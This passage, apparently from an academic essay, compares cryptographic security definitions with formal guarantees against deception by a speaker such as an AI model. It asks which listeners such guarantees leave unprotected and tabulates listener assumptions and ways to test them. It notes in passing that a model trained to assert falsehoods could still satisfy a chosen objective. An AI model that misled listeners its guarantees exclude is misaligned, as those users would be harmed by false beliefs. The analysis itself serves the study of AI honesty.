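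Assuming φ is a reasonable way to make progress, because it separates what one can prove from what someone has to decide, but someone still has to choose φ. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that φ "may encode normative assumptions", and they leave it to the system's designers or a policy to supply it. They also accept that if developers deliberately train a model to say that elephants can fly, this answer meets the system's objectives. Choosing φ is therefore like choosing the reference speaker, since a proof based on a bad choice would be just as valid.

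### Who loses protection

A security definition can leave out an adversary who could try 2²⁵⁶ keys without reducing anyone's protection, because nobody can build a machine that does this. But if a definition of deception leaves out a listener, that listener loses protection. This happens to a consumer when a court finds her reading of a claim unreasonable.

Excluding some listeners involves much less of a value judgement than excluding others. Leaving out Carl is close to leaving out the impossible machine, since no speaker can both inform Rosa and protect him with the same words. One more sentence would have protected the readers who misunderstood the loan advertisement, so leaving them out is more of a value judgement. A developer who restricts a promise should say why it leaves out each group. Otherwise it might use "we can't protect everyone", which is true because of listeners like Carl,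 as an excuse for not protecting people it could easily have protected.

Cryptographers make value judgements too. SSH encrypts the length of each packet to make it harder for an eavesdropper to learn from the pattern of traffic. Albrecht and colleagues considered sending the length unencrypted, which would stop their attacks but reveal packet lengths to eavesdroppers and make it easier to overload a server with bad packets. They suggest that preventing such overloading need not be an overriding concern for a protocol like SSH. An operator whose server keeps crashing might disagree, and a dissident whose pattern of messages could give her away might object to revealing the lengths. Rogaway argues that the field itself is "socially constructed", meaning that its choice of problems and definitions reflects the culture of cryptographers more than mathematical necessity.

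The two restrictions therefore differ in degree. People in both fields decide whose risks to take seriously. Cryptographers usually agree that the adversary should fail and argue about the resources required and which attacks to include, whereas the dispute about listeners is over which members of the audience the speaker owes an accurate belief.

### What each listener restriction assumes

The table lists the main restrictions on listeners, what a speaker has to assume to apply each promise to real people, and how to check that assumption. It omits the comparison with a reference speaker, which covers every listener but assumes the reference speaker is honest.

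| Listeners covered | Assumption about real listeners | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who ignores empty messages | They don't change their minds when a message carries no information | Send them messages chosen at random and see whether their beliefs move |
| Correctly informed Bayesians | They know how common each state is and how the speaker behaves in each, and they use Bayes' rule | Ask them to predict what the speaker will say in known cases, then compare their updated beliefs with the calculated ones |
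| Bayesians who misjudge the speaker by at most δ | Their estimate of each message's probability is within a factor of exp(δ) of the true one | Compare their predictions with a record of what the speaker said, although rare messages need a very long record |
| Credulous listeners | They take each message at its accepted meaning, believe it and read nothing into omissions | Ask what they believe after each message, including about matters it didn't mention |
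| Modelled listeners | Users form beliefs as the model predicts | Compare the model's predictions with the beliefs of real users, separately for groups who may be more susceptible |
| Reasonable listeners in law | They understand the message in a way that a court would accept as reasonable | Use surveys with a control group and earlier judgments, though a survey can't decide what is reasonable |
| Listeners who follow a checking procedure | They carry out each check correctly with probability at least c, even when the speaker tries to confuse them | Give them false claims with persuasive defences and count how often they make a mistake |
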